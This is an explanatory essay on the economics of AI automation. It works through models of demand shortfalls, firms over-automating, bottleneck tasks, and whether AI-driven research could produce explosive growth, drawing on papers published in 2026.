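In nearly all the models so far, somebody buys everything the economy produces. Households spend part of their income and firms spend the rest on machines, so output depends only on technology, capital and hours worked. In a recession, however, firms cannot sell all they could make, so they produce less and dismiss staff, and output falls below potential output. Automation could have the same effect, because it moves income from workers, who spend most of their income, to owners of capital, who spend a smaller share of theirs.

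Popular writers on automation have long argued that weak demand can hold back the gains from AI, but growth theory mostly ignored the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* (2018), Gries and Naudé built one of the first growth models to include it. They wanted to explain why AI was advancing while unemployment stayed low and wages and productivity grew slowly.

### What happens when the big spenders lose their income

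Economists call the fraction of an extra unit of income that a household spends its marginal propensity to consume. In Imas's example it is 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. Workers receive 60% of income, so on average people spend 0.62 of each extra unit (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). They also spend 38 whatever their income, which Imas calls baseline consumption. Firms produce only what they can sell, so

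output = 38 + 0.62 × output

which gives 38 / 0.38 = 100.

Now suppose AI takes over most work and the labour share drops to 5%. The average propensity to consume falls to 0.235, because nearly all income goes to owners. Prices fall by 30%, which lets people buy more. But Imas assumes that they already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. Output becomes 40 / 0.765, or about 52. This is little more than half of what the economy made before, although it could now make far more.

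The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when goods get cheaper. With the same propensities to consume, output falls whenever the labour share drops below these levels:

| Rise in baseline consumption | Labour share below which output falls |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| 5% (the example) | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |

The example leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, at 15% of output, baseline consumption has to be 23 for output to start at 100. If firms keep investing 15% of output after the labour share collapses, output falls to 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37. Investment makes the slump deeper here because firms that expect to sell less also buy fewer machines. Investment would have to exceed half of output to keep output at 100.

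Interest rates would normally close part of that gap. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, rates fall, which makes borrowing cheaper for firms and saving less attractive for households. Imas's slump lasts only if rates cannot fall far enough, for example because they have reached zero and people would rather hold cash than lend at a loss.

Imas doubts that output would fall. He expects the labour share to shrink gradually and by less than in the example, since people will keep an advantage in work that needs physical presence or personal trust. He also thinks people will find new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and video games, and that firms will invest to supply them. He expects governments to expand social insurance or set up a public wealth fund before output fell.

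The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. In the example, where baseline consumption rises 5%, output falls if the labour share drops from 60% to below 57%. A gradual and partial change therefore avoids a fall in output only if people respond strongly to lower prices or interest rates fall enough to support spending. The argument about new wants is stronger because it gives a reason to doubt the assumption that produces the figure of 52. Imas concludes that weak demand will probably slow growth without reversing it.

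### The same technology can bring a slump or a boom

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) focus on interest rates in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, machines do 40% of tasks and people do the rest, and capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners like holding wealth for its own sake, and they save a larger share of any extra income as they get richer. AI then raises the share of tasks that machines can do from 40% to 43%.

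Suppose the central bank holds the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) at its old level, and firms invest just enough to replace worn-out machines. Workers spend all their wages, so owners have to buy the rest of the output, either to consume or as new machines. Before the change, owners buy 40 out of an output of 100. If output stayed at 100 after the change, owners would receive 43 but want to spend only slightly more than 40. Firms would be left with unsold goods and cut production. They would stop cutting when output fell to 40 / 0.43, or about 93, because the owners' 43% share would then be worth 40 again.

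In this model, letting firms choose their investment does not change the result, because automation makes machines more useful, weak sales make them less useful, and the two effects cancel.

Fornaro and Wolf compare this slump with an economy in which the central bank always keeps everybody employed. The long-run figures below follow from their parameter values.

| | Before | Real interest rate stays the same | Central bank keeps full employment |
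|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Wages | 60 | 53 | 62.7 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47.3 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Stock of machines | 100 | 100 | 123 |
| Real return on capital | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

In the slump, workers lose 12% of their income and owners lose nothing. In the boom, everybody eventually gains, but workers' consumption drops at first because the labour share falls immediately and the extra machines take years to build. Without those machines, full employment would raise output by only 0.6%, so almost all of the 10% rise in potential output comes from investment.

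The two outcomes differ only in the return on capital, which settles 0.8 percentage points lower in the boom. This makes the slump look avoidable, because a central bank that saw employment fall by 13% would cut interest rates by that much if it could. Fornaro and Wolf use the fixed rate as a benchmark and do not predict a slump. They argue that the outcome depends on policy, and that monetary policy may have trouble preventing a slump on its own.

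### Early inflation and interest rates at zero

One difficulty is that automation of this kind raises prices at first. Before firms have built more machines, output per worker has barely increased, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 57%. Employers will keep everybody on only if an hour of work costs them about 4% less in real terms. Since they rarely cut money wages, prices have to rise instead, by almost 5% if the change comes all at once. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, automation spreads over several years, so inflation is milder. It later dips slightly below target as new machines raise productivity.

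This contradicts the common view that AI holds prices down by raising productivity. Fornaro and Wolf attribute that view to Kevin Warsh, who was then in line to chair the US Federal Reserve. A central bank that acted on it might be surprised by inflation and respond by raising rates, which would reduce employment. But if AI cut costs a lot while replacing few workers, prices would fall and the central bank would not have to choose between controlling inflation and protecting jobs.

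The other difficulty comes after the investment boom. Interest rates rise at first because firms invest heavily in automation, but weak consumption later pulls them below their old level. The central bank controls the rate on safe bonds, which may already be close to zero because people accept a lower return on bonds than on machines. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, bonds initially pay a real return of 0.5%, but their parameter values imply that full employment eventually requires about −0.4%. If the rate cannot go below zero, output ends up only about 2% higher instead of 10%.

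For simplicity, Fornaro and Wolf assume that the real interest rate cannot fall below zero. In practice, this limit applies only to the nominal rate, the rate before subtracting inflation, which cannot go much below zero. If people expect 2% inflation, a nominal rate of zero means a real rate of −2%, well below what the example needs. An economy with normal inflation would therefore escape this trap unless the shift of income were larger.

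Fornaro and Wolf propose that the government pay part of firms' wage bills, or cut taxes on labour, and tax owners to cover the cost. In the example, a subsidy of 5% would return workers' share of income to 60% (57 / 0.95) and bring output back to about 100, even if the central bank did nothing. The subsidy would also cut the cost of labour by 5%, roughly enough to cancel the initial rise in prices. The calculation assumes that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. If the economy were already at full employment, extra spending by workers would lead the central bank to raise interest rates, and firms would invest less.

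### Why each firm automates too much

A single firm has no reason to worry about the spending lost when it cuts jobs, since its own staff buy only a tiny part of what it sells. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas work out how much this distorts firms' decisions when they all sell in the same market.

Each of N firms has the same number of jobs and decides what fraction x of them to automate. A worker costs w and an AI system that does the same job costs c, so automating a job saves s = w − c. A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost pay, from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product, so each automated job reduces the industry's sales by

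ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

All firms sell at the same price and share sales equally. Profit per job is therefore

profit = profit without automation + s × x − ℓ × (average x of all firms) − (k/2) × x²

The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the firm's work. It rises faster and faster because firms automate the easiest jobs first, and k sets how steeply it rises.

When a firm automates one more job it saves s, but it bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. The rest falls on its rivals. It therefore automates until

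x = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could agree on a common rate, they would count the whole loss and choose (s − ℓ) / k. The rate they choose separately is higher by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30% of lost pay. With a wage of 100, s is 70 and ℓ is 35. In the table, k is 100.

| Number of firms | Jobs each firm automates | Jobs automated if firms cooperate | Fall in workers' income | Gain in profit per job |
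|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 24.5% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% | 36.8% | 4.6 |
| 7 | 65% | 35% | 45.5% | 1.6 |
| very many | 70% | 35% | 49% | 0 |

When there are many firms, they automate at twice the cooperative rate, and their owners gain nothing from it. Every firm can foresee this, but its best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so none of them automates less. Promising to automate less would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking the promise.

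The gap grows with the number of firms because each one bears a smaller part of the loss. Competition is therefore the cause here, whereas Barkan originally blamed the fall in output on a lack of it. Better AI widens the gap further through the Red Queen effect. If AI produces 10% more in each job it takes over, a firm with many rivals expects to win up to 10% of a job's revenue from them for every job it automates, on top of the 70 it saves.

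Output does not fall in this model, however. Every job yields one unit of product whether a person or an AI system does it, so the industry makes as much as before and the price drops until customers buy it all. Goods that displaced workers can no longer afford go to other customers at a lower price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the losses in money and acknowledge that, with more productive AI, this understates what consumers gain. Output would fall only if prices were also slow to adjust, so that firms cut production instead, as in Imas's example.

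Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it causes other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With seven firms in the example, the tax is 30% of the wage. A universal basic income would not change the rate of automation, because it adds the same amount to sales however many jobs a firm automates. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), one extension of *The AI Layoff Trap*, adds the skills that firms lose when they automate, but each firm bears that loss itself, so the right tax stays the same.

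### Owners who spend and wages that fall

In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's product and wages never change. Both assumptions exaggerate the trap, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax them in turn.

Suppose owners spend a fraction h of their profit on the product. Leaving aside the cost of fitting AI into the firm, total sales stop falling once h reaches ℓ/s. In the illustration that is 35/70, or one half, the same fraction that workers spend. The fractions match because each automated job moves 70 of income from the worker to the owners: the worker loses 70, after recovering 30 elsewhere, and the firm saves 70.

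Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners spend enough to close the gap, and they point out that when ℓ is larger than s, owners could not close it even by spending everything. But ℓ is larger than s only if AI is expensive, in which case much of the missing income has gone to AI suppliers. In the model, suppliers spend none of that income on the industry's product. That assumption is reasonable for one small industry, but in the economy as a whole, AI suppliers pay staff, builders and power companies, who also buy things.

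Firms would still automate more than the cooperative rate. With seven firms and h at one half, each firm would automate about 61% of its jobs instead of 65%. The cooperative rate maximises the firms' joint profit, and a cartel with that aim would want its customers to be well paid even if total sales were not falling. The remaining gap between the firms' rate and the cooperative rate is therefore a poor guide to whether automation harms the economy.

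Falling wages also weaken the result without removing it. If the wage in the illustration fell from 100 to 60, s would fall to 30 and ℓ to 21. With many firms, each would automate 30% of its jobs instead of 70%, but the cooperative rate would fall proportionally more, from 35% to 9%. The people who kept their jobs would earn 40% less, which would also depress spending, and they could buy less unless prices fell too.

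In the strongest published reply, *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) do not dispute that firms depend on one another's payrolls. They study service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that already use AI. Each firm either keeps its full team or replaces part of it. A full team does better work, so the firm keeps more of each sale after paying for AI, but it has to pay salaries even when business is slow.

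An invented example shows how this changes the result. Each firm pays 80 for a full team or 60 for a smaller one. After AI fees it keeps 90% of sales with a full team and 70% with a smaller one. Workers spend half of their pay at local firms, and customers from elsewhere spend 65 at each firm. If all firms keep full teams, each sells 105 (65 + 40). If all of them cut, each sells 95. A firm's profit is then:

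| | Others keep full teams | Others cut their teams |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its full team | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| The firm cuts its team | 13.5 | 6.5 |

Each firm does best by doing what the others do. The region can settle with all firms cutting their teams or all keeping them, and every firm is better off if all keep them. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, cutting is more profitable for a firm whatever the others do. This difference affects how long a policy must last. Banerjee and Wang show that payments from firms that cut their teams to firms that keep them can return the economy to the better outcome without public money, after which the government can end the payments. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax would have to stay in place until displaced workers' incomes recovered.

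Banerjee and Wang also let wages fall and let local people own the firms. Both outcomes are still possible with flexible wages, as long as people readily work less when pay drops. Local ownership doesn't remove the bad outcome either, because AI fees still leave the region. Their model describes a city or a local labour market, though, and the money that leaves it goes elsewhere. A region, or perhaps a country that imports its AI, could therefore fall into the slump they describe while the places that supply AI grow.

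It is hard to say which of the two models fits better. The answer depends on whether skilled staff still add enough value to the service to cover their cost in a good market, and better AI may change whether they do.

Neither paper presents evidence that such a trap exists yet. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect it to show up as falling profits in industries with many small firms and mass layoffs, and they say displacement is not yet large or fast enough. A revised abstract, reprinted in the newsletter Unpopular Front, sets their model in a "transitioning economy".

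### The argument over an AI slump in early 2026

In February 2026, the investment research publisher Citrini Research released *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imagined account of the near future. In it, firms replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and firms respond to weaker sales by automating more. Loans to companies and homeowners go bad, and unemployment passes 10%. Share prices fell in the week the account became widely known, and many economists responded to it.

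Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objected first to what Citrini called "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates. Albrecht argued that all output is by definition somebody's income, so if wages shrink, the money goes to owners, who spend some of it and save the rest. This is a good argument against Ghost GDP, but it does not rule out a slump, because income equals output at any level of output. In Imas's example, both are 100 before AI takes over and 52 afterwards.

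The stronger objection is that somebody borrows what owners save and invests it. Albrecht pointed to hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies were putting into data centres, and noted that Citrini's story depends on consumption collapsing during an investment boom. On the financial site Finviz, the commentator MacDonell added that the US economy was short of supply rather than demand, and that the Federal Reserve still had room to cut interest rates.

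In Citrini's scenario, the labour share falls ten points, from 56% to 46%. With Fornaro and Wolf's parameter values, a fall of the same size, from 60% to 50%, would eventually require a real interest rate on bonds of about −1.9%. A central bank can just reach that rate if people expect inflation of 2%. So the economists were probably right that ordinary monetary policy could handle a change of this size, if it came slowly enough for firms to build the extra machines. But the central bank would then have almost no room to cut rates in the next recession, and it could not offset a larger fall in the labour share. If the labour share fell further, only public spending or transfers to people who spend more of their income could keep output at potential.

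Albrecht also argues that cheaper services leave customers with money for other things, and that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. If AI is 100 times better than people at coding and ten times better at caring for patients, then to provide as much care as a person does in an hour, it gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who provides that care gives up only one hour of coding, so people do the caring. There is therefore work for people to do, but it may not pay enough. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall, and if they fall below what people are willing or able to work for, output drops for the same reason as in Barkan's model.

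The main historical evidence against a lasting slump is that new products and occupations have absorbed displaced workers in the past. The venture capital firm a16z relied on this evidence in its optimistic case about AI and jobs. Fortune (2026) contrasted that case with the view of Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI, that if developers build artificial general intelligence, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution". The disagreement is about whether AI will also be able to do the new jobs. If it can, people may still want new products, but making them will not give displaced workers an income to buy them.

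Automation can lower consumption even when firms invest everything that people save. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy with flexible prices and no shortage of demand. The outcome depends on who owns the gains from automation, whether displaced workers can acquire better-paid skills, and how quickly AI makes existing equipment obsolete. In the bad case, which Bayraktar calls a stress test, the economy ends up with less capital and less consumption than it would have without automation. The assumptions are harsh, with equipment wearing out at 18.5% a year instead of 6% when automation is at about half of its maximum. In the good case, with broader ownership and less obsolescence, output, consumption and capital all rise. A rough comparison with US data puts the United States near the boundary between the two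 cases.

Moving income back to workers can raise or lower output, depending on whether the economy is short of spending or short of machines. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, where spending is short, it would raise output. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), new kinds of work for people raise the labour share from about 40% to about 60%. Because workers save less than owners, the economy then has less to invest, which holds output down slightly.

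## Why a one-time gain raises the level of output but not its long-run growth

If people keep working the same hours, savers pay for new machines and customers buy what the machines make, a better technology raises output. A single improvement, however large, can speed up growth only for a while, and the long-run growth rate usually stays the same.

### What extra capital adds to the gain

The standard demonstration is the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, a year before his work on growth accounting. Output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α). People work the same hours every year and save a fraction s of output, which becomes new machines, while a fraction δ of the old machines wears out. The stock of machines stops changing when saving just covers the wear:

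s × Y = δ × K

Capital therefore ends up at a fixed multiple of output, K = (s/δ) × Y. Putting this into the production formula and solving for output per unit of labour gives

Y / L = A^(1/(1−α)) × (s/δ)^(α/(1−α))

The exponent on A is 1/(1−α), so a permanent 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output per worker by 1/(1−α) per cent, or 1.5% if α is one third. The technology directly adds the first 1%. People save part of the extra output and invest it in machines, which add another third of a per cent. Investing part of that output adds a ninth, and so on. The total gain levels off at 1.5% because 10% more machines need 10% more replacements but add only about 3% to output.

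The earlier example of a one-time 10% improvement, in an economy growing by 2% a year, left out these extra machines. If 5% of all machines wear out each year, the extra ones add about 0.16 percentage points a year to growth over the next fifteen years. By then, they have had half of their eventual effect on output. Output ends up about 15% above its old path instead of 10%.

Real technologies spread slowly, which makes a level effect hard to recognise while it is happening. If the same 10% arrived evenly over ten years, growth would be about 3% for a decade. In year eight, the growth figures would look the same as those of an economy whose growth had risen permanently.

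If TFP grows at a rate g every year, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α). A rise in TFP growth from 1% to 1.4% a year would raise long-run growth in output per worker from 1.5% to 2.1%.

One-time automation can raise long-run growth if it increases the share of tasks that machines do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which output combines many tasks and machines do a share α of them. Long-run growth in this model is g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), so raising α raises growth. If TFP grows by 1% a year and machines go from doing a third of the tasks to half, long-run growth rises from 1.5% to 2%, even though the automation happened only once.

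Aghion and his co-authors think this prediction is wrong. If it were right, two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income, but neither rose for most of the twentieth century. One possible reason, from Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, is that people invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones. Aghion and his co-authors propose another, which depends on how easily one task can substitute for another.

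### Bottleneck tasks

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, a huge amount of one task can make up for a shortage of any other, but most real work isn't like that. A hospital with unlimited free X-ray analysis still needs nurses. The elasticity of substitution, which earlier measured how readily customers switch between two firms, here measures how readily one task replaces another. When it is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes and the scarcest ones limit total output.

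With an elasticity of 0.5, the production function is simple enough to work by hand. Take ten equally important tasks and ten workers, and write X₁ for the amount done of the first task, X₂ for the second, and so on:

output = 10 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/X₁₀)

With one worker on each task, every X is 1 and output is 1. If machines do one task in unlimited amounts at no cost, that task's term in the sum drops to zero, and the ten workers spread over the other nine tasks, with 10/9 of a worker on each. The sum is then 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, and output is 10/8.1, or about 1.23. If machines do five of the tasks, each remaining task gets two workers and output is 4. If they do nine, all ten workers do the last task and output is 100.

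| Tasks that machines do for free | Output (elasticity 0.5) | Same, but displaced workers stay idle | Output (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 27 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 720 |

Output is 1/(1 − β)^(1/(1−σ)), where β is the share of tasks that machines do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, making half of all tasks free multiplies output by four, and then growth stops. It resumes only if machines take over more tasks. If they took over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, output would grow by about 4% a year for as long as that continued.

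Wages also rise in this economy, as fast as output does, because the machine-made tasks are free and all income goes to workers. In Barkan's economy, by contrast, one kind of machine can do everything, which lowers all wages.

The idea behind the formula goes back to the economist William Baumol, who noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of GDP. Farming became so productive that it is now a tiny part of rich economies, while services, which change slowly, take up a growing share of spending. The same has happened with computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Charles Jones as saying that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Information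 technology still accounts for only a few per cent of US output.

If machines cost something and their number grows with saving, automation raises the share of spending that goes to machine-made tasks, while the falling price of those tasks lowers it. Aghion and his co-authors show that these two effects can balance if a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. Growth is then steady, and capital's share settles at around a third even as machines approach 100% of the tasks. This fits the twentieth century much better than Zeira's version, but it means that this steady growth may need a steady flow of automation to continue.

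### Free software and free thinking

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same logic to AI. Let s be the share of GDP that now goes to some group of tasks, and let machines do those tasks without limit. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% richer. With 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1%. They also consider AI that does everything a person can do at a computer. They estimate that this is half of all paid work, and so a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19%.

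That seems very little for unlimited free thinking, partly because the formula holds the amount of all other work fixed. It therefore matches the third column of the table, where displaced workers stay idle. If the former office workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%, even with no new machines. The actual gain in the first few years is probably nearer the low figure, since it takes time to retrain an accountant as an electrician. In both cases, the gain raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

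### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much of past growth came from machines taking over more tasks. In their model a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing, just as in Barkan's model the first machines to automate bring almost no gain. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task and people mostly don't. TFP growth is therefore

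baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Total factor productivity (TFP) in US private business has grown by 1.2% a year since 1950. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Capital's share of income averaged 35%, so this gap accounts for all of the 1.2%, and baseline growth is about zero.

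They next suppose that firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them a new task. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would then have disappeared. Machines limited to the same tasks would have become steadily cheaper and less important, as in Baumol's farming example, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%.

The estimate requires the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical office collects. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and their result depends heavily on it. If tasks were automated at half the rate ChatGPT estimated,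 the gap in productivity growth between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result nearly disappears. The elasticity matters less, though setting it to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87% to 57%. Jones and Tonetti mark the March 2026 version as preliminary.

### Growth through ideas

Machines improve because people have ideas about how to improve them. An idea differs from a machine in that everyone can use it at once, so a better design helps a million factories as easily as one. Models of growth through ideas usually describe the discovery of new ones with a formula like this:

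growth of A = c × research effort / A^b

A is the stock of ideas, and c is a constant. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

If b is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. If b is above zero, growth with a fixed number of researchers keeps slowing, so steady growth requires more researchers every year. The long-run growth rate of A then equals the growth rate of research effort divided by b. Jones and Tonetti use figures from a 2020 study that imply a b of 3, so research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1% a year.

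Suppose b is 3 and AI assistants bring a one-time doubling in how much every scientist gets done. The growth of A jumps from 1% to 2% a year. But the extra ideas use up easy discoveries sooner, so half of the additional growth is gone after about fourteen years, and A eventually returns to growing by 1% a year. A ends up 26% higher than it would have been (2 to the power one third), and output, with the capital that follows, ends up about 41% higher. That gain is worth about twenty years of normal growth, but it is a level effect because the long-run growth rate is unchanged.

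Some historical evidence supports this view. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that includes electric light, antibiotics, the computer and the internet, several of which also made research faster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, takes seriously the possibility that such inventions only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because none of those inventions could do research by itself.

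### When AI does the research

If AI takes over research tasks bit by bit, the extra growth again lasts only as long as the takeover continues. Aghion and his co-authors treat research, like production, as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. As Jones puts it, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, if free machines take over 2% of the remaining research tasks every year, effective research effort grows by 4% a year on top of the 3% from new researchers. This raises the long-run growth of ideas from 1% to about 2.3% a year.

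Under full automation, no step needs a person, so research effort no longer depends on population. It depends on the number and quality of AI researchers, and their own discoveries improve both. Suppose a 1% rise in A raises research effort by m per cent. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(m−b). If m is less than b, diminishing returns outweigh the added research effort and growth fades. If m is greater than b, each discovery speeds up the next, and the formula gives infinite output at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the sensible reading is that growth keeps accelerating until it hits a limit that the model leaves out.

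In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the condition for explosive growth across several kinds of research at once. They describe two feedback loops. In the technological one, progress in one field speeds up research in others, as when better AI software helps engineers design chips. In the economic one, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, a singularity follows within six years when AI does all software research and only 5% of tasks elsewhere. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

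Jones and Tonetti simulate the same kind of feedback and get a much slower acceleration. They measure the strength of the feedback by Φ, the percentage by which a lasting 1% rise in research spending eventually raises output. When Φ is below 1, each round of the loop is smaller than the last. They run the model once with AI continuing the pattern of US business since 1950, and once with machines everywhere starting to improve as fast as computers have.

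| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement minus people's, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Feedback strength, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Output growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

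The figures are from the March 2026 version. Jones's May 2026 slides give somewhat higher figures, with growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast case.

In the slow case, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but only over centuries. That long-run figure is unreliable because it is very sensitive to Φ. It equals Φ × n / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1%, so a Φ of 0.8 instead of 0.95 would give 4%. The forecast for the next few decades is much less sensitive to the model's assumptions. Whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97% of them makes no visible difference for 75 years.

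In the fast case, by Jones and Tonetti's rough calculation, a feedback of that strength would reach infinity in about 23 years without bottlenecks and in almost 40 with them. Their model therefore still produces explosive growth, but only once machines can do the last few essential tasks. Davidson and colleagues get it much sooner because they assume that software research has no human tasks left.

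AI might also change which ideas people look for. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, so firms first aim for more radical inventions. But AI also helps competitors replace those inventions sooner, which shortens the inventor's monopoly and makes risky long-range projects less profitable. Past a certain level of automation, firms may turn to small, safe improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster because innovations come more often, but in some of the model's simulations, knowledge growth rises and then falls. The paper also cites a study of scientific articles from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%.

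### The same formula, a tenfold difference

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are about level effects. Two of the best known, both from 2024, are by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel. Both use a version of Hulten's theorem, and multiply four numbers to get the rise in TFP over ten years. MIT Stone Center sets the numbers side by side:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
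|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| Rise in TFP per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

The gap is tenfold because each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is higher and the differences multiply. With the extra capital from Solow's model, and α at one third, output would eventually rise by about 1% on the lower estimate and 10% on theirs.

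Acemoglu's inputs are low partly because he expects AI to save less on complicated work than on the easy tasks that early experiments measured. That was a reasonable guess in 2024. AI can now do much longer and harder tasks, so his first two inputs probably understate what is technically possible, though firms may take years to make use of it.

A 2026 model by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors uses a similar formula with three scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks, firms use it in 20% of the cases within those tasks, and TFP rises by 0.7% over the six years to 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50% of tasks, firms use it in 60% of cases, cost savings are much larger, and TFP rises by 13.4%, or about 2.1 points a year.

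Even in the extreme scenario, the formula leaves out discoveries that AI makes, and the case for explosive growth depends on them.

### The case for explosive growth and the replies to it

The best-known survey of the case for explosive growth from AI is Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). In Solow's model, growth runs out because firms can build more machines but not more people. If AI can do nearly all work, firms can build workers too. Doubling machines and AI workers then doubles output, and the extra research raises it further, so the next doubling takes less time. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence was not yet justified. *Economic Growth under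 Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many growth models that allow the same outcome.

The most direct reply is *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026). They agree that growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth, and they expect AI's abilities to keep rising very fast. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

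Part of their argument is that people should guess how rich the economy will be in fifteen years before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. This is a good check on careless forecasts, but the fact that growth seems implausibly large isn't evidence that it won't happen.

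They then list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what machines make, without shifting to personal services, scarce land or anything else that machines can't supply. Somebody must buy the output, and firms must invest. AI-driven cyber attacks must not destroy much of what the economy produces. Automated research must make technology grow explosively.

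The second condition is Baumol's point again and is probably the hardest to meet. The fifth looks stronger than necessary. In the economy with 300 machines, where unattended machines could make everything, owners who saved 30% of their income got long-run growth of 10% a year with no further improvement in technology. Once people are no longer needed, building more machines can therefore be enough for fast growth. A shortage of sites, power or buyers could slow construction, but the first three conditions cover these problems well.

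Moll has bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. He could win this bet even if growth were far faster than most economists expect.

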